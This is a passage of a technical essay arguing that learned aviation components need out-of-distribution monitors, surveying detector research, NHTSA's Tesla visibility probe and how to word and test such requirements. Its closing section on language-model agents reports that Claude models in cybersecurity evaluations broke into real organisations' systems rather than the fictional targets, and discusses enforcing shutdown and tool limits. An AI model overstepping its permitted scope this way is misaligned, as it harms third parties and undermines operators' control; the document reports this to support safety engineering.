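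The perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests with new classes, where OOD detection should do best. It missed more with covariate shift and attacks, and in those tests it also rejected many correct answers. With new classes, there were no correct answers to reject.

The 7% figure depends on the mix of images, which is likely to be less favourable to OOD detection in service. One of the networks tested was right on 93.7% of ordinary images. If half of all inputs belonged to new classes, a perfect detector would catch about 94% of that network's errors. If only 1% did, it would catch about 14%, because most of the errors would be on ordinary images. OOD detection can therefore catch a smaller share of errors when the training data matches real use more closely.

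Guérin and colleagues also question whether the training distribution has a usable boundary. As they brightened images step by step, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and then 37.9%. A developer can't tell from these figures at which step the images became OOD, so they have to choose one, and the choice affects every detection rate measured afterwards.

Six detectors ranked differently when judged by how many errors they caught than when judged by how many unfamiliar images they caught. The researchers therefore recommend testing monitors against the model's actual errors, which requires only labelled images and the model's answers. They also found that building a box monitor only from training images the network had classified correctly raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. Dario and colleagues adopted this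 step in their runway monitor.

### Current results for object detection

Recent out-of-distribution detectors are much better than the four simple measurements in the runway experiment, but their results vary widely with the test. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) compares 14 methods. The object detectors were trained on either the 20 classes in PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, or the classes in BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. They were then tested on images of other objects. The table gives some of the results for unfamiliar images from MS-COCO.

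| Method | Missed at 5% false alarms, everyday / driving | AUROC, everyday / driving |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 72% / 81% | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| Energy score | 57% / 60% | 0.84 / 0.77 |
| Mahalanobis distance, standard form | 97% / 57% | 0.58 / 0.88 |
| SAFE, a small extra network that reads features | 51% / 24% | 0.79 / 0.92 |
| PLUM, Lee and colleagues' method | 44% / 24% | 0.91 / 0.95 |

PLUM is a version of the Mahalanobis distance, and two changes account for its lead over the standard form. The first is that it takes its features from the last layer before the detector's final layers. Those final layers exist only to separate the known classes, so they tend to discard whatever else makes an unknown object different. On the everyday photographs, PLUM's AUROC averaged 0.93, compared with 0.65 for the same method applied to a late layer.

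PLUM also compares each box only with ordinary boxes of similar size, and treats boxes cut off by the edge of the image separately. Without this step, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms on the driving scenes gave from 0% to 37%, depending on the size and position of the box. The step narrowed that range to between 2.6% and 5.8%. A sign is smallest in the image when it is farthest away, so an OOD monitor with a single threshold might raise most of its false alarms just as the sign detector should be starting to confirm the sign.

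The results also show why one measure is not enough. With everyday photographs and unfamiliar images from another source, OpenImages, PLUM had a higher AUROC than SAFE (0.95 compared with 0.91). But at a 5% false-alarm rate, PLUM missed 29% of the unfamiliar objects and SAFE missed 24%, so a developer who needed that rate would choose SAFE.

Part of PLUM's success in that test may have little to do with objects. When Lee and colleagues placed boxes on empty background, PLUM still partly distinguished the two image collections, with an AUROC of 0.735. In their other three tests, the AUROC for background boxes stayed close to 0.5.

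All these figures leave out unknown objects that the network never draws a box around, because the methods score only boxes. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found in *FindMeIfYouCan* that the network drew no box in up to 59% of the images in one of the standard test sets. They also found people and dining tables, both known classes, in the supposedly unfamiliar images. They removed such images, sorted the rest by how closely the unknown objects resemble known ones, and counted how many labelled unknown objects each method found.

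On average, the methods correctly identified about 14% of unknown objects that resemble known ones, such as a fox when the network was trained to detect dogs. For the least similar objects, the figure was about 3% for output methods and 9% for feature methods. The networks mostly drew no box around these objects, but more often labeled the similar ones as known objects. These tests came before PLUM, but PLUM also needs a box, so it would not recover the missed objects. Lowering the network's own confidence threshold would produce more boxes to judge, but also more false ones.

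For the sign detector, a missed object is more dangerous than a false detection. If the network labels a red advertising board as a sign, an out-of-distribution score for that box might prevent an unneeded alert. But if the network draws no box around a flickering LED sign, there is no box to score. A monitor that scores the whole image might still flag it, although the LED sign would change only a small part of the image.

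### Current results for classification

A classifier gives one answer for the whole image, so it can't ignore the object in the same way. How hard it is to detect unfamiliar images depends mainly on how closely they resemble the known classes. Researchers call similar images near OOD and dissimilar ones far OOD. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a detector built on a network that compares images with text. When the known classes were the 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs, the detector missed 18% of a set of texture images but 61% of NINCO, a carefully checked set of near-OOD images. When the known classes were ten kinds of animal and vehicle, it caught every handwritten digit.

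*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) builds a harder test from images that ImageNet mislabelled. An earlier review could not assign 2,597 validation images to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Annotators examined each one using image searches and AI descriptions, and agreed that 655 showed something identifiable outside those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Because these images were collected in the same way as the ordinary ones, a detector can't succeed by recognising that they come from a different source.

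The study paired eight ordinary classifiers with 21 detectors. The best pair, a network with roughly seven billion parameters and a refined form of the Mahalanobis distance, missed 64% of the out-of-distribution images at a 5% false-alarm rate. For ResNet50, a much older and smaller network, the best detector missed 80%. The study also tested networks that compare images with text, but no combination in the study missed fewer than 51%.

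Benchmarks can also make a detector look worse than it is. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector for scanned documents that scored an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, although memos had been used to train the model and fit the detector. The detector correctly classified them as familiar, which the test counted as errors. After Balachandran retrained the model without memos, the AUROC was 0.911. A supplier's figure may therefore be too low because the test was badly built, or too high because it was easy.

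### What no detector can learn from ordinary data alone

Some of the difficulty would remain with any method. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) analyses the problem with "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning theory, in which a task is learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, will very probably come as close as desired to the best possible result. The paper gives a condition that must hold for OOD detection to be learnable, and uses it to prove that OOD detection is not learnable in several settings.

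Suppose one ordinary taxiing image in 1,000 shows a sign half washed out by glare. If the unfamiliar inputs in service never look like this, the detector should accept such images. But if a lens coating fails and fills the video with them, nearly all such images will come from the fault, and the detector should reject them. The training data are identical in both cases, so an algorithm trained only on those data will treat these images the same way in both and be wrong in one. More training images would not help, because the algorithm lacks information about the faults.

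Fang and colleagues note that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) go further in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, calling the existing theory "highly pessimistic". They distinguish uniform from non-uniform learnability. Roughly, uniform learnability requires a single number of examples that is enough in every case, while non-uniform learnability is weaker and lets the number vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, and they provide algorithms for the learnable cases. This advance in the theory is less useful to a developer, who may not know in advance which case applies and therefore how many images to collect.

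### The "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues object to the methods themselves. OOD detection is meant to determine whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Feature methods instead measure whether the network's internal values are far from those seen in training, and output methods measure whether the network is unsure which known label to choose. A network trained only on known classes has no reason to learn what would distinguish inputs from a different distribution.

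In one demonstration, a small network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its task had not required it to separate dogs from cats, so the two had largely the same features, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Scores based on the network's output failed for a different reason. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the network is rightly unsure which label to give. The scores separated these photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

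To estimate how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both ordinary and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. On a set of near-OOD images, even this classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 with the largest network they tried. Choosing the most relevant features for each unfamiliar set improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best choice for one set made the results worse on others.

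They also examined the usual remedies:

- **Training with unfamiliar examples.** This helped on most new classes, but it reduced the network's accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%.
- **Adding an "anything else" class.** A network that had seen cups in this class could reject bottles and cans, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which were closer to its known class of porcupines.
- **Measuring the model's uncertainty about its own parameters.** This uncertainty shrinks as ordinary training data accumulate, although unfamiliar inputs don't become any rarer.
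- **Larger networks.** These did better, but slowly on near-OOD images.

Modelling the ordinary data directly doesn't avoid the problem, because a model of P(x) estimates how probable an input is, and an improbable input can still be ordinary. In an example from Li and colleagues, ordinary values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −3 and 3 are equally improbable as ordinary values, so a detector based on P(x) treats them alike. However, 3 is about 55 times as probable under the unfamiliar curve as under the ordinary one, while −3 is about 3,000 times less probable. The detector should therefore flag 3 but not −3, which it can't do without information about the unfamiliar values.

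Later work mostly supports the argument. In 19 properly built tests, Balachandran found that a classifier given labelled unfamiliar examples reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. But Balachandran distinguishes this limit from faults in the tests, which developers can fix.

Lee and colleagues' results qualify the argument but don't refute it. Li and colleagues usually took features from just before the final classification step, where a network has already discarded much of the information it doesn't use to classify. PLUM's improvement from using an earlier layer suggests that some of this loss is avoidable. Li and colleagues also estimated the limit with a linear classifier, which could have missed differences that a more flexible one would find. Neither an earlier layer nor a more flexible classifier would help in the glare example, because the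 images themselves are the same.

Their argument also matters less if the purpose is to catch the model's errors. A monitor that answers the "wrong" question about distributions may still be useful if its alarms coincide with mistakes often enough. In the runway experiment, the model made errors on 20% of all images, 38% of those the out-of-model-scope monitor rejected, and 21% of those the OOD monitor rejected. But the dogs that look like cats are a problem for both purposes, since the network will classify them as cats with high confidence, and a monitor that uses the same features will accept that classification. To catch that mistake, a monitor needs information that the network doesn't use, such as an airport map, a second sensor or features from a network trained for a different task.

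## Why detection should be a requirement, and how to write it

OOD detectors miss many unfamiliar inputs and reject many that the model would have got right, so a developer might reasonably ask why anyone should require one. The argument has five premises:

1. Test results are evidence only about inputs like those in the test.
2. In service the component will also receive other inputs, often with no sign in its output that anything is wrong.
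3. The system then needs a fallback.
4. A fallback helps only if a signal triggers it in time.
5. Developers seldom design, budget for or verify something that no requirement asks for.

If these are true, the requirements should include a timely signal whenever the component meets conditions in which nobody has shown that it works. An OOD detector, range checks, other sensors and comparisons between models are all ways to produce that signal, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

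### From test evidence to a warning

Cima and colleagues describe the assumption behind test evidence as double-sided. The images used in development must be a fair sample of the conditions of use, and so must the images the component receives in service. A developer can check the development images before delivery, but the service images don't exist yet, so something has to check them as they arrive. If they differ from the development images, the component may still work well, but the developer no longer has evidence that it does. Hodge and colleagues likewise make every safety claim conditional on the operational design domain (ODD).

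A component's output often doesn't show that its input is out of distribution. The sign detector outputs "no" for nearly all of a taxi run, and also when glare hides a sign. A confidence score may not help, because a model learns to predict its uncertainty from its training data. As Cima and colleagues point out, that prediction makes sense only for inputs from the same distribution.

They also show how much a warning can matter, using the example of a camera system that looks for nearby aircraft and advises the pilots. They rate a failure of this system as minor if it alerts the crew, who will then look for traffic themselves. They rate the same failure without an alert as major, or as hazardous when another aircraft poses a threat at the time. On large airliners, the usual limit on a failure's probability falls by a factor of 100 from minor to major, and again from major to hazardous. A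 developer who cannot promise a warning may therefore have to make the failure itself 100 or even 10,000 times rarer.

The claim that developers neglect what nobody requires is the hardest to prove, because it concerns how organisations behave, but the structure of safety cases gives it some support. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues' method for building safety cases, the team responsible for a learned component assumes that the requirements it receives are correct, and the safety process for the whole system has to check them. If nobody at the system level required detection, the component team can complete its safety argument without it.

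### Tesla's driver assistance in reduced visibility

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating failures of this kind in cars. Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, can steer and brake but needs a driver to supervise it. It relies entirely on cameras to see the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

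NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. When the cameras never detect a vehicle, the rest of the system responds as if the road were empty.

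We can't tell from the crashes how often the software fails, because crash reports leave out the drives on which it warned the driver in time. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA has not concluded that they have a defect. The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly.

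This is good evidence that a component can encounter ordinary bad conditions and fail without warning. It is weaker evidence that a requirement would have helped, because Tesla had built a detector before any of the nine crashes and would already have met a requirement simply to have one. Neither of NHTSA's summaries gives the detection rate or warning time that Tesla was aiming for. Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA, and by its own analysis the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

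In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 questions, NHTSA is now asking for the missing figures. The letter could almost serve as a template for a detection requirement. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise, what threshold triggers each alert, and how many true and false detections Tesla counted. Another question is about a 2024 change, when Tesla turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its chime.

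NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 and upgraded it on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including one about what Tesla gave up to reduce false detections. The investigation still appears to be open in December 2026, with no recall announced.

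### An illustration with the braking system

The braking example shows how quickly an untested condition can use up a failure budget. These figures are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose each taxi operation involves one No Entry sign, and 1% of operations bring a condition that was absent from the tests, such as glare from a new glass terminal. In that condition, the network's miss rate per image rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The component still needs 6 detections out of 12 images to confirm a sign, so with independent misses it fails with probability

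Σ C(12, i) · 0.6<sup>i</sup> · 0.4<sup>12−i</sup> ≈ 0.665, for i from 7 to 12

It therefore misses the sign in about 67% of these operations. In ordinary operations it misses about 5 signs in 100,000, so the overall failure probability is

0.01 × 0.665 + 0.99 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.0067

The safety assessment allowed a failure rate of 0.0002, and the component now fails about 33 times that often. It could have passed every test run before the terminal opened.

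Now add a monitor that catches a share d of the operations in which the component would fail, and assume that an alarm always makes the operation safe. The component stays within its budget if

(1 − d) × 0.00665 + 0.00005 ≤ 0.0002

which requires d to be at least 0.977. The monitor has to catch about 97.7% of these operations.

False alarms also matter because ordinary operations are 99 times as common as those in the bad condition. The table shows the results for 10,000 operations if the monitor catches 97.7% of those in the bad condition.

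| False alarms in ordinary operations | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98 | 495 | About one in six |
| 1% | 98 | 99 | About half |
| 0.1% | 98 | 10 | About nine in ten |

The required detection rate depends heavily on how common the condition is. If it affects one operation in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the monitor needs to catch only about 77% of the failures. If it affects fewer than about one in 4,400, the component stays within its budget without a monitor.

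The best present detectors would barely meet this requirement in one test and would miss it in a harder one. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of ordinary images and raises an alarm when it flags at least 6 in a set of 12. If its errors are independent, a false alarm would occur in about one set in 90,000. Fifteen minutes of taxiing produce about 750 sets, so just under 1% of ordinary operations would have a false alarm. To catch 97.7% of operations in the bad condition, the monitor would have to flag about 73% of the images taken there. The best methods in Lee and colleagues' test on driving scenes flagged 76% of unfamiliar objects at the same 5% false-positive rate. The best combination in Rozumnyi and colleagues' harder test flagged 49% of unfamiliar images, and a monitor at that level would raise an alarm in fewer than 60% of the affected operations.

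Neither result is conclusive, because the monitor's errors on successive images are no more independent than the detector's. Engineers therefore have to measure detection over whole taxi operations.

### What happens after the alarm

A detection rate of 97.7% is too low in practice because no fallback always works. If crews catch the sign in only nine out of ten operations after an alarm, the system would still exceed three times its budget even with a perfect monitor. The monitor's detection rate multiplied by the fallback's success rate must be at least 97.7%, so a monitor that catches 99% of failures needs a fallback that works at least 98.7% of the time.

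A good fallback for the braking system would tell the crew that the alert is unavailable and have them slow down. Relying on their lookout alone may work after a camera fault, but a low sun dazzles the pilots as well as the camera. At 10 knots, with Pai's figures for reaction time and braking, the aircraft needs about 18 metres to stop instead of 66. The pilots have longer to look, and the camera takes about 130 images between 85 metres and the last safe point to brake, instead of 12.

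If the crew are told that sign alerts are unavailable, they must find the sign themselves before they can brake, so they need more warning than an alert would give them. If finding a sign takes three seconds, on top of the three that Pai allows for reacting to one, the message must reach them at least 112 metres from the sign at 30 knots. That is farther away than the distance at which the detector starts working. A monitor can detect fog, glare and a dirty lens early enough because they spoil the image well before any sign comes into range, but it cannot detect a new type of sign that early.

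Other systems have no comparably easy fallback. Cima and colleagues think defining a safe state may be the hardest part of the whole operation. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but stopping on a runway or a motorway may be more dangerous than continuing, and it disrupts other traffic. The switch to the fallback can also introduce faults. Cima and colleagues warn that unexpected interactions between the parts may make the combined system less safe than the original, so the safety assessment has to cover the switch as well as the component and the monitor.

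### Objections

An out-of-distribution input does not always cause an error, and a model can also err on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues found that even a perfect OOD detector would miss many of a model's errors. Those errors are on familiar inputs, so the limit on the error rate already covers them. In the illustration, ordinary failures take up 5 in 100,000 of the budget, and the monitor need not catch any of them. However, a requirement that merely counts unfamiliar images is inadequate, because a monitor could meet it by flagging the many foggy images that the detector reads correctly while accepting the few that it misreads. The detection rate should therefore apply to operations in which the component would fail.

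Developers can specify and test detection of unknown inputs, even though nobody can list every unforeseen condition or measure a detection rate over all of them. Fang and colleagues also proved that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect unknown inputs from ordinary data. But many dangerous conditions are well known. NHTSA calls glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common" in its letter to Tesla. A developer can name such conditions and set a detection rate for each. For the rest, independent testers can choose conditions that the monitor's designers did not know about, much as manufacturers test smoke detectors on a few standard fires without knowing what will burn. Developers should still run these tests, although a pass can't show that the monitor will detect every unforeseen condition.

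Cima and colleagues criticise a different idea, that developers can do less work on a complex component if it has a trusted monitor and a trusted backup. The American standards body ASTM described this arrangement in a 2017 standard for unmanned aircraft, but Cima and colleagues note that EASA does not recognise the standard as a means of compliance. They doubt that the monitor could stay simple, because recognising danger may take a system as complex as the one being monitored. Engineers could then probably build something more reliable by putting that complexity into the component itself. Even a perfect monitor would only report each failure and would not make the component do its job.

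The Tesla case suggests that the concern is realistic. In its letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the size of the training, validation and test sets behind two versions of "Vision Failsafe", so the software that checks the cameras was presumably trained on data too. Cima and colleagues also describe an automated taxiing system whose monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation place it too far from the centre line, if a conventional vision program's output differs from the neural network's, or if an autoencoder flags the images as unfamiliar. The system's developers did not consider the autoencoder trustworthy enough to enforce safety.

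All this is a strong case against using a monitor to excuse a weak component, but not against having one. Cima and colleagues themselves call OOD detection essential and want developers to analyse it statistically in the same way as the main function. A learned monitor doesn't need a second monitor to check it, because the failure budget can include the share of failures it misses. Its task may also be easier than the main function's. Software can detect that glare has washed out half the picture even if it can't find the sign behind the glare.

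A component supplier may argue, largely correctly, that detection is the system's job. Cima and colleagues stress that safety belongs to the whole system in its environment, not to a sensor or a monitor, and a component supplier controls neither the cockpit display nor the crew's procedures. The requirement should therefore start at the level of the braking system, which must not leave the crew relying on an alert that isn't working. Engineers can then divide this requirement among the system's parts. The learned component might check its images, the navigation system might supply speed and position, and the controller might warn the crew. If a conventional sensor can detect the condition reliably, the component may not need an OOD detector. But some monitors need values from inside the network, which a sealed component won't provide unless the system team asks for them.

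The objection that false alarms damage trust is harder to answer. A crew making four flights a day, with one taxi operation per flight, would get an alarm about every four days at the 5% rate in the table, but a real one only about every 25 days. Pilots might well stop slowing down for the alarms. At the 1% rate, they would get an alarm about every 13 days, and half would be real. The requirement therefore has to limit false alarms as well as set a detection rate, since a monitor that always raised an alarm would meet any detection rate. If no available monitor can meet both, the developer has to narrow the ODD or improve the component.

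The detection rate should also be put in writing because complaints about false alarms can lead developers to make a detector less sensitive. Customers complain about unnecessary warnings but don't notice a missing one until something happens. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to list every change it has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections in poor visibility, and any effect on the share of real ones it caught. Tesla's reasons for softening the colour and sound of its warning are not public. If the requirements set a minimum detection rate, developers have to check how many real detections they would lose before they raise a threshold to please customers.

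The last objection is that simple range checks or more training data would achieve the same result with less effort. For some components, such as the collision-avoidance networks described earlier, range checks are nearly enough. For images, checks on brightness or contrast may be too shallow, but Cima and colleagues suggest measuring these separately in different parts of the image, which could reveal a patch of glare that an average over the whole picture hides. A developer should include these checks because they take little effort, and then find out what they miss.

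More training data is the better remedy whenever the team knows what is missing. If developers add enough images of the new glare to bring the miss rate back to 0.1, and confirm this by testing, they no longer need an alarm for it. Tesla has similarly tried to improve the images its cameras capture. NHTSA reviewed an April 2025 earnings call in which Tesla said that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation from glare. The agency has since asked for test results and for any changes to the failsafe's thresholds that followed. The thresholds matter because a team that believes it has solved glare may relax the alarm for dust and fog as well.

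But data collection cannot cover every condition, because some are too dangerous or too expensive to record, as Hodge and colleagues note. A developer who wants to leave out the monitor would have to show that untested conditions as bad as the one in the illustration affect fewer than one operation in 4,400. For 95% confidence, the developer would need to observe about 13,300 representative operations without encountering such a condition. If the developer can do this and can expect the airports to stay much the same, the objection succeeds.

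### Wording the requirement

EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* calls for OOD detection but leaves the wording and numbers to the developer. The text below is one possible version for the braking system, using the figures from the illustration. "Tested conditions" means those in which the component stayed within its own limit on missed signs during testing.

| Element | Illustrative requirement |
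|---|---|
| What to detect | The monitor shall raise an alarm when glare, fog, dust, dirt on the lens, camera movement or any other condition outside the tested conditions would prevent the component from confirming a sign. |
| Detection rate | For each kind of condition in the acceptance test, the monitor shall raise an alarm on at least 99% of the approaches on which the component fails to confirm the sign. |
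| False alarms | The monitor shall raise an alarm in no more than 1% of taxi operations in tested conditions. |
| Time limit | At 30 knots, the warning shall reach the crew at least 112 metres before the sign. |
| Response | The braking system shall show the alert as unavailable and sound a tone. The crew shall be able to silence the tone but not remove the message while the condition lasts. |
| Independence | The monitor shall use the camera's images before any brightness correction, and at least one of its checks shall use no values from the sign-detection network. |
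| Assurance level | Developers shall build the monitor to at least the level of the component it monitors. |
| Record | The system shall store every alarm with its cause and images, and the images from every approach where the map shows a sign but the system gave neither an alert nor an alarm. |

The required detection rate is 99%, not 97.7%, to leave room for a fallback that sometimes fails. It applies to each kind of condition separately because an average could hide the fact that a monitor always catches fog but never dust. The wording avoids the ambiguous phrase "unlike its training data". Engineers know where the sign is on a test approach, so they can check whether the component confirmed it and whether the alarm came in time.

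The time limit needs an exception for conditions that appear only with the sign, such as a flickering LED sign, because the monitor can't warn of these at 112 metres. The developer should list these exceptions, along with any other conditions the monitor is known to miss, so that the safety assessment can deal with them another way. For example, an airport survey before the airline starts using a new airport would find the LED signs.

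The rule about brightness correction addresses a problem that Cima and colleagues describe. Preprocessing can brighten a very dark image until its average brightness is normal, but it can't restore detail that the camera never captured. A monitor placed after that step would measure a normal brightness and accept an image in which the sign is lost. The requirement for a check that doesn't use the network addresses a similar weakness, since whatever causes the network to make mistakes can also disturb its internal values. Both checks still depend on the same camera, so they are only partly independent.

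Cima and colleagues propose that the network, the software that filters its answers and the OOD monitor should together have a high assurance level that a backup cannot lower. The sign detector's level is low only because its failure is rated minor, and that rating depends on pilots looking out as carefully as they did before they had the system. If trials showed that pilots look out less carefully with it, a silent failure should be rated more severe, and both the component and its monitor would need more rigorous development.

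### Testing with conditions the designers have not seen

If the monitor's designers have images of fog, glare and dust, they can tune the monitor until it catches all three. A good result on more images of fog, glare and dust then reveals little about ice on the lens. To learn about unfamiliar conditions, testers have to hold out whole kinds of condition, not just individual images:

1. Engineers group the conditions by cause. Fog and mist belong together, because a monitor tuned on mist has in effect already seen fog.
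2. During development, the designers leave out one group at a time, tune the monitor on the others and test it on the missing one. This tells them which designs cope with something new.
3. A separate team prepares further kinds and keeps them secret. Hodge and colleagues' causes of distribution shift are a useful guide, and the team could include at least one equipment fault, one change in the surroundings and one condition that was hard to collect.
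4. When the design is final, the team tests the component, the monitor and the cockpit warning together, with a real camera where possible. It counts the approaches on which the component fails, and how many of these produced an alarm in time.
5. Pilots then taxi in a simulator with the alert unavailable, so that the team can measure how often the fallback works.

The required rates determine the size of the test. To be 95% confident that the monitor catches at least 99% of failures in one kind of condition, the team needs to observe about 300 failures with no missed alarms. If the component fails on 67% of approaches in that condition, this takes about 450 independent approaches, or 4,500 for ten kinds of condition. Showing with the same confidence that the fallback succeeds at least 98.7% of the time takes about 230 independent simulator runs without a missed sign. A project that already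 needs more than 26,000 approaches to test the detector can easily run these tests too.

A pass establishes much less about conditions that nobody tested. If the monitor succeeded on all ten secret kinds, and those ten were a random sample of everything that could go wrong in service, the team could be 95% confident that it handles at least 74% of kinds. To claim 99% with the same confidence, the team would need about 300 kinds, and few teams could think of that many. The sample also isn't random, because testers choose conditions they can imagine and reproduce. The test also doesn't measure how often untested conditions occur, so the 1% in the illustration remains a judgement until there are service records.

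The safety assessment should therefore report the measured detection rate for the kinds of OOD data tested separately from the estimated rate for all other kinds. The estimate should be lower. Cima and colleagues ask developers to quantify the residual probability that OOD data escape detection. For images, that number will depend heavily on expert opinion.

A secret kind of condition also can't be reused once the designers know about it. If the monitor fails on ice and the designers correct it, the next test needs a new kind, so the testers should prepare more kinds than they expect to use. After delivery, the stored images of approaches with neither an alert nor an alarm will supply others, including some that the testers did not think of.

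## Components built on general-purpose AI models

The sign detector does one job with one kind of input. Developers also build components on large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text and then trained further to follow instructions. The same model can translate a letter, write a program or answer a question about brakes. If a developer gives it tools, such as a database search, and lets it run repeatedly until it finishes a task, the result is an agent.

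Suppose the airline adds a maintenance assistant of this kind. It reads the alarms that the sign detector stored overnight, consults the manual and drafts a work order to clean or realign a camera. A mechanic then approves the order. All six of EASA's headings apply to this assistant, but the developer has to change what they write under some of them.

### Behaviour described in prose

Companies that train general models describe the intended behaviour in long public documents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the Model Spec, which covers the models behind ChatGPT. The Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority, so a user cannot override OpenAI's hard safety rules but can change defaults such as tone. Anthropic has a "constitution" for its Claude models. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. In *Microsoft's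 new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, Woollacott (2026) reports that Microsoft is not yet training on the draft and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

Parts of the Model Spec are harder to test than a conventional requirement. Under its clause on side effects, for example, the model should minimise irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the objective and reduce bad surprises, while still finishing the task quickly and effectively. An engineer can measure whether the sign detector confirms a sign before 66 metres, but can't measure a "bad surprise" until someone decides who must be surprised and how badly.

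For the maintenance assistant, a developer could replace part of the clause with two verifiable requirements: the assistant shall not delete or overwrite any record, and it shall not issue a work order without a mechanic's approval. Ordinary software can enforce both by denying the assistant the necessary permissions. The original clause is still useful because it covers actions nobody thought to list, such as drafting orders to clean every camera in the fleet on the same night.

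OpenAI's test for a well-written rule is whether one reader, given a realistic prompt, can write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly within or outside the rule. A developer could measure this by asking two reviewers to judge whether each of 200 actions proposed by the assistant breaks the rule. If they disagreed about 30 of them, the developer could not reliably tell whether the assistant met a limit of one violation in 100.

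OpenAI also publishes a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. This is a good way to find rules that a model misunderstands, but, as with the tests of the sign detector's monitor, a few passes cannot establish a low failure rate. OpenAI also uses more targeted tests.

Microsoft's draft helps with scoring because it requires the model to treat any violation of the code as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). If the assistant produced a correct work order by using a mechanic's password, a tester would therefore mark the run as failed. The draft also requires that models never resist shutdown, which no finite number of tests can establish. The developer can rely less on the model's compliance by requiring the surrounding program to cut off all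 the assistant's tools within a second of a stop command, whatever the model outputs.

These documents are more like the sign detector's labelling instructions than a specification. People can review them, but the model's behaviour still comes from training. OpenAI concedes that training can't cover every situation, and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons. A sign detector, for example, might learn that wet tarmac means no sign. OpenAI also usually writes the Model Spec to be up to three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour. An aviation authority would not normally approve a part if its maker knew it did not yet meet the requirements, so the Model Spec works better as a target for development than as a standard for acceptance.

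It also describes only the model. OpenAI points out that the product around the model includes monitoring and other layers. *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Microsoft likewise regards its code of conduct as no substitute for other safety processes. Microsoft's transparency report describes an internal standard that now has different requirements for models, platform services and applications, and separates developers' duties from deployers'. The maintenance assistant is an application, so its developer has to write most of its requirements, whoever trained the model.

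### Operating limits from the surrounding system

The sign detector's ODD lists speeds, distances and weather. A language model accepts any text, so a similar list of input ranges would exclude almost nothing. The developer has to set limits on the system around the model instead. The limits below are illustrative.

| Parameter | Limit for the maintenance assistant | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
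| Task | Work orders for the braking system's cameras | A filter that rejects orders for other parts |
| Tools | Alarm records, manual search, draft orders | The program that runs the model, which offers no others |
| Permissions | Read records, write drafts | The assistant's database account |
| Network | The airline's maintenance servers | A firewall, tested before each run |
| Users | Licensed mechanics | The login system |
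| Length of a run | 50 uses of a tool | A counter |

Engineers can verify most of these limits by conventional methods, because ordinary software enforces them. The limit on the task is the hardest to verify, since a filter may have to interpret free text to tell a camera fault from a brake fault. Microsoft already requires customers who build applications on its AI services to put strong technical controls on inputs and outputs, including the applications' decisions and actions.

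EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants what a system should not be used for. That list can't be completed for a general-purpose model, so the developer should name the permitted uses and block all others.

### The 2026 test incidents

Three incidents at Anthropic show what can happen when developers state an operating limit without enforcing it. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests its hacking ability with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how, in each incident, a Claude model broke into real organisations' systems instead.

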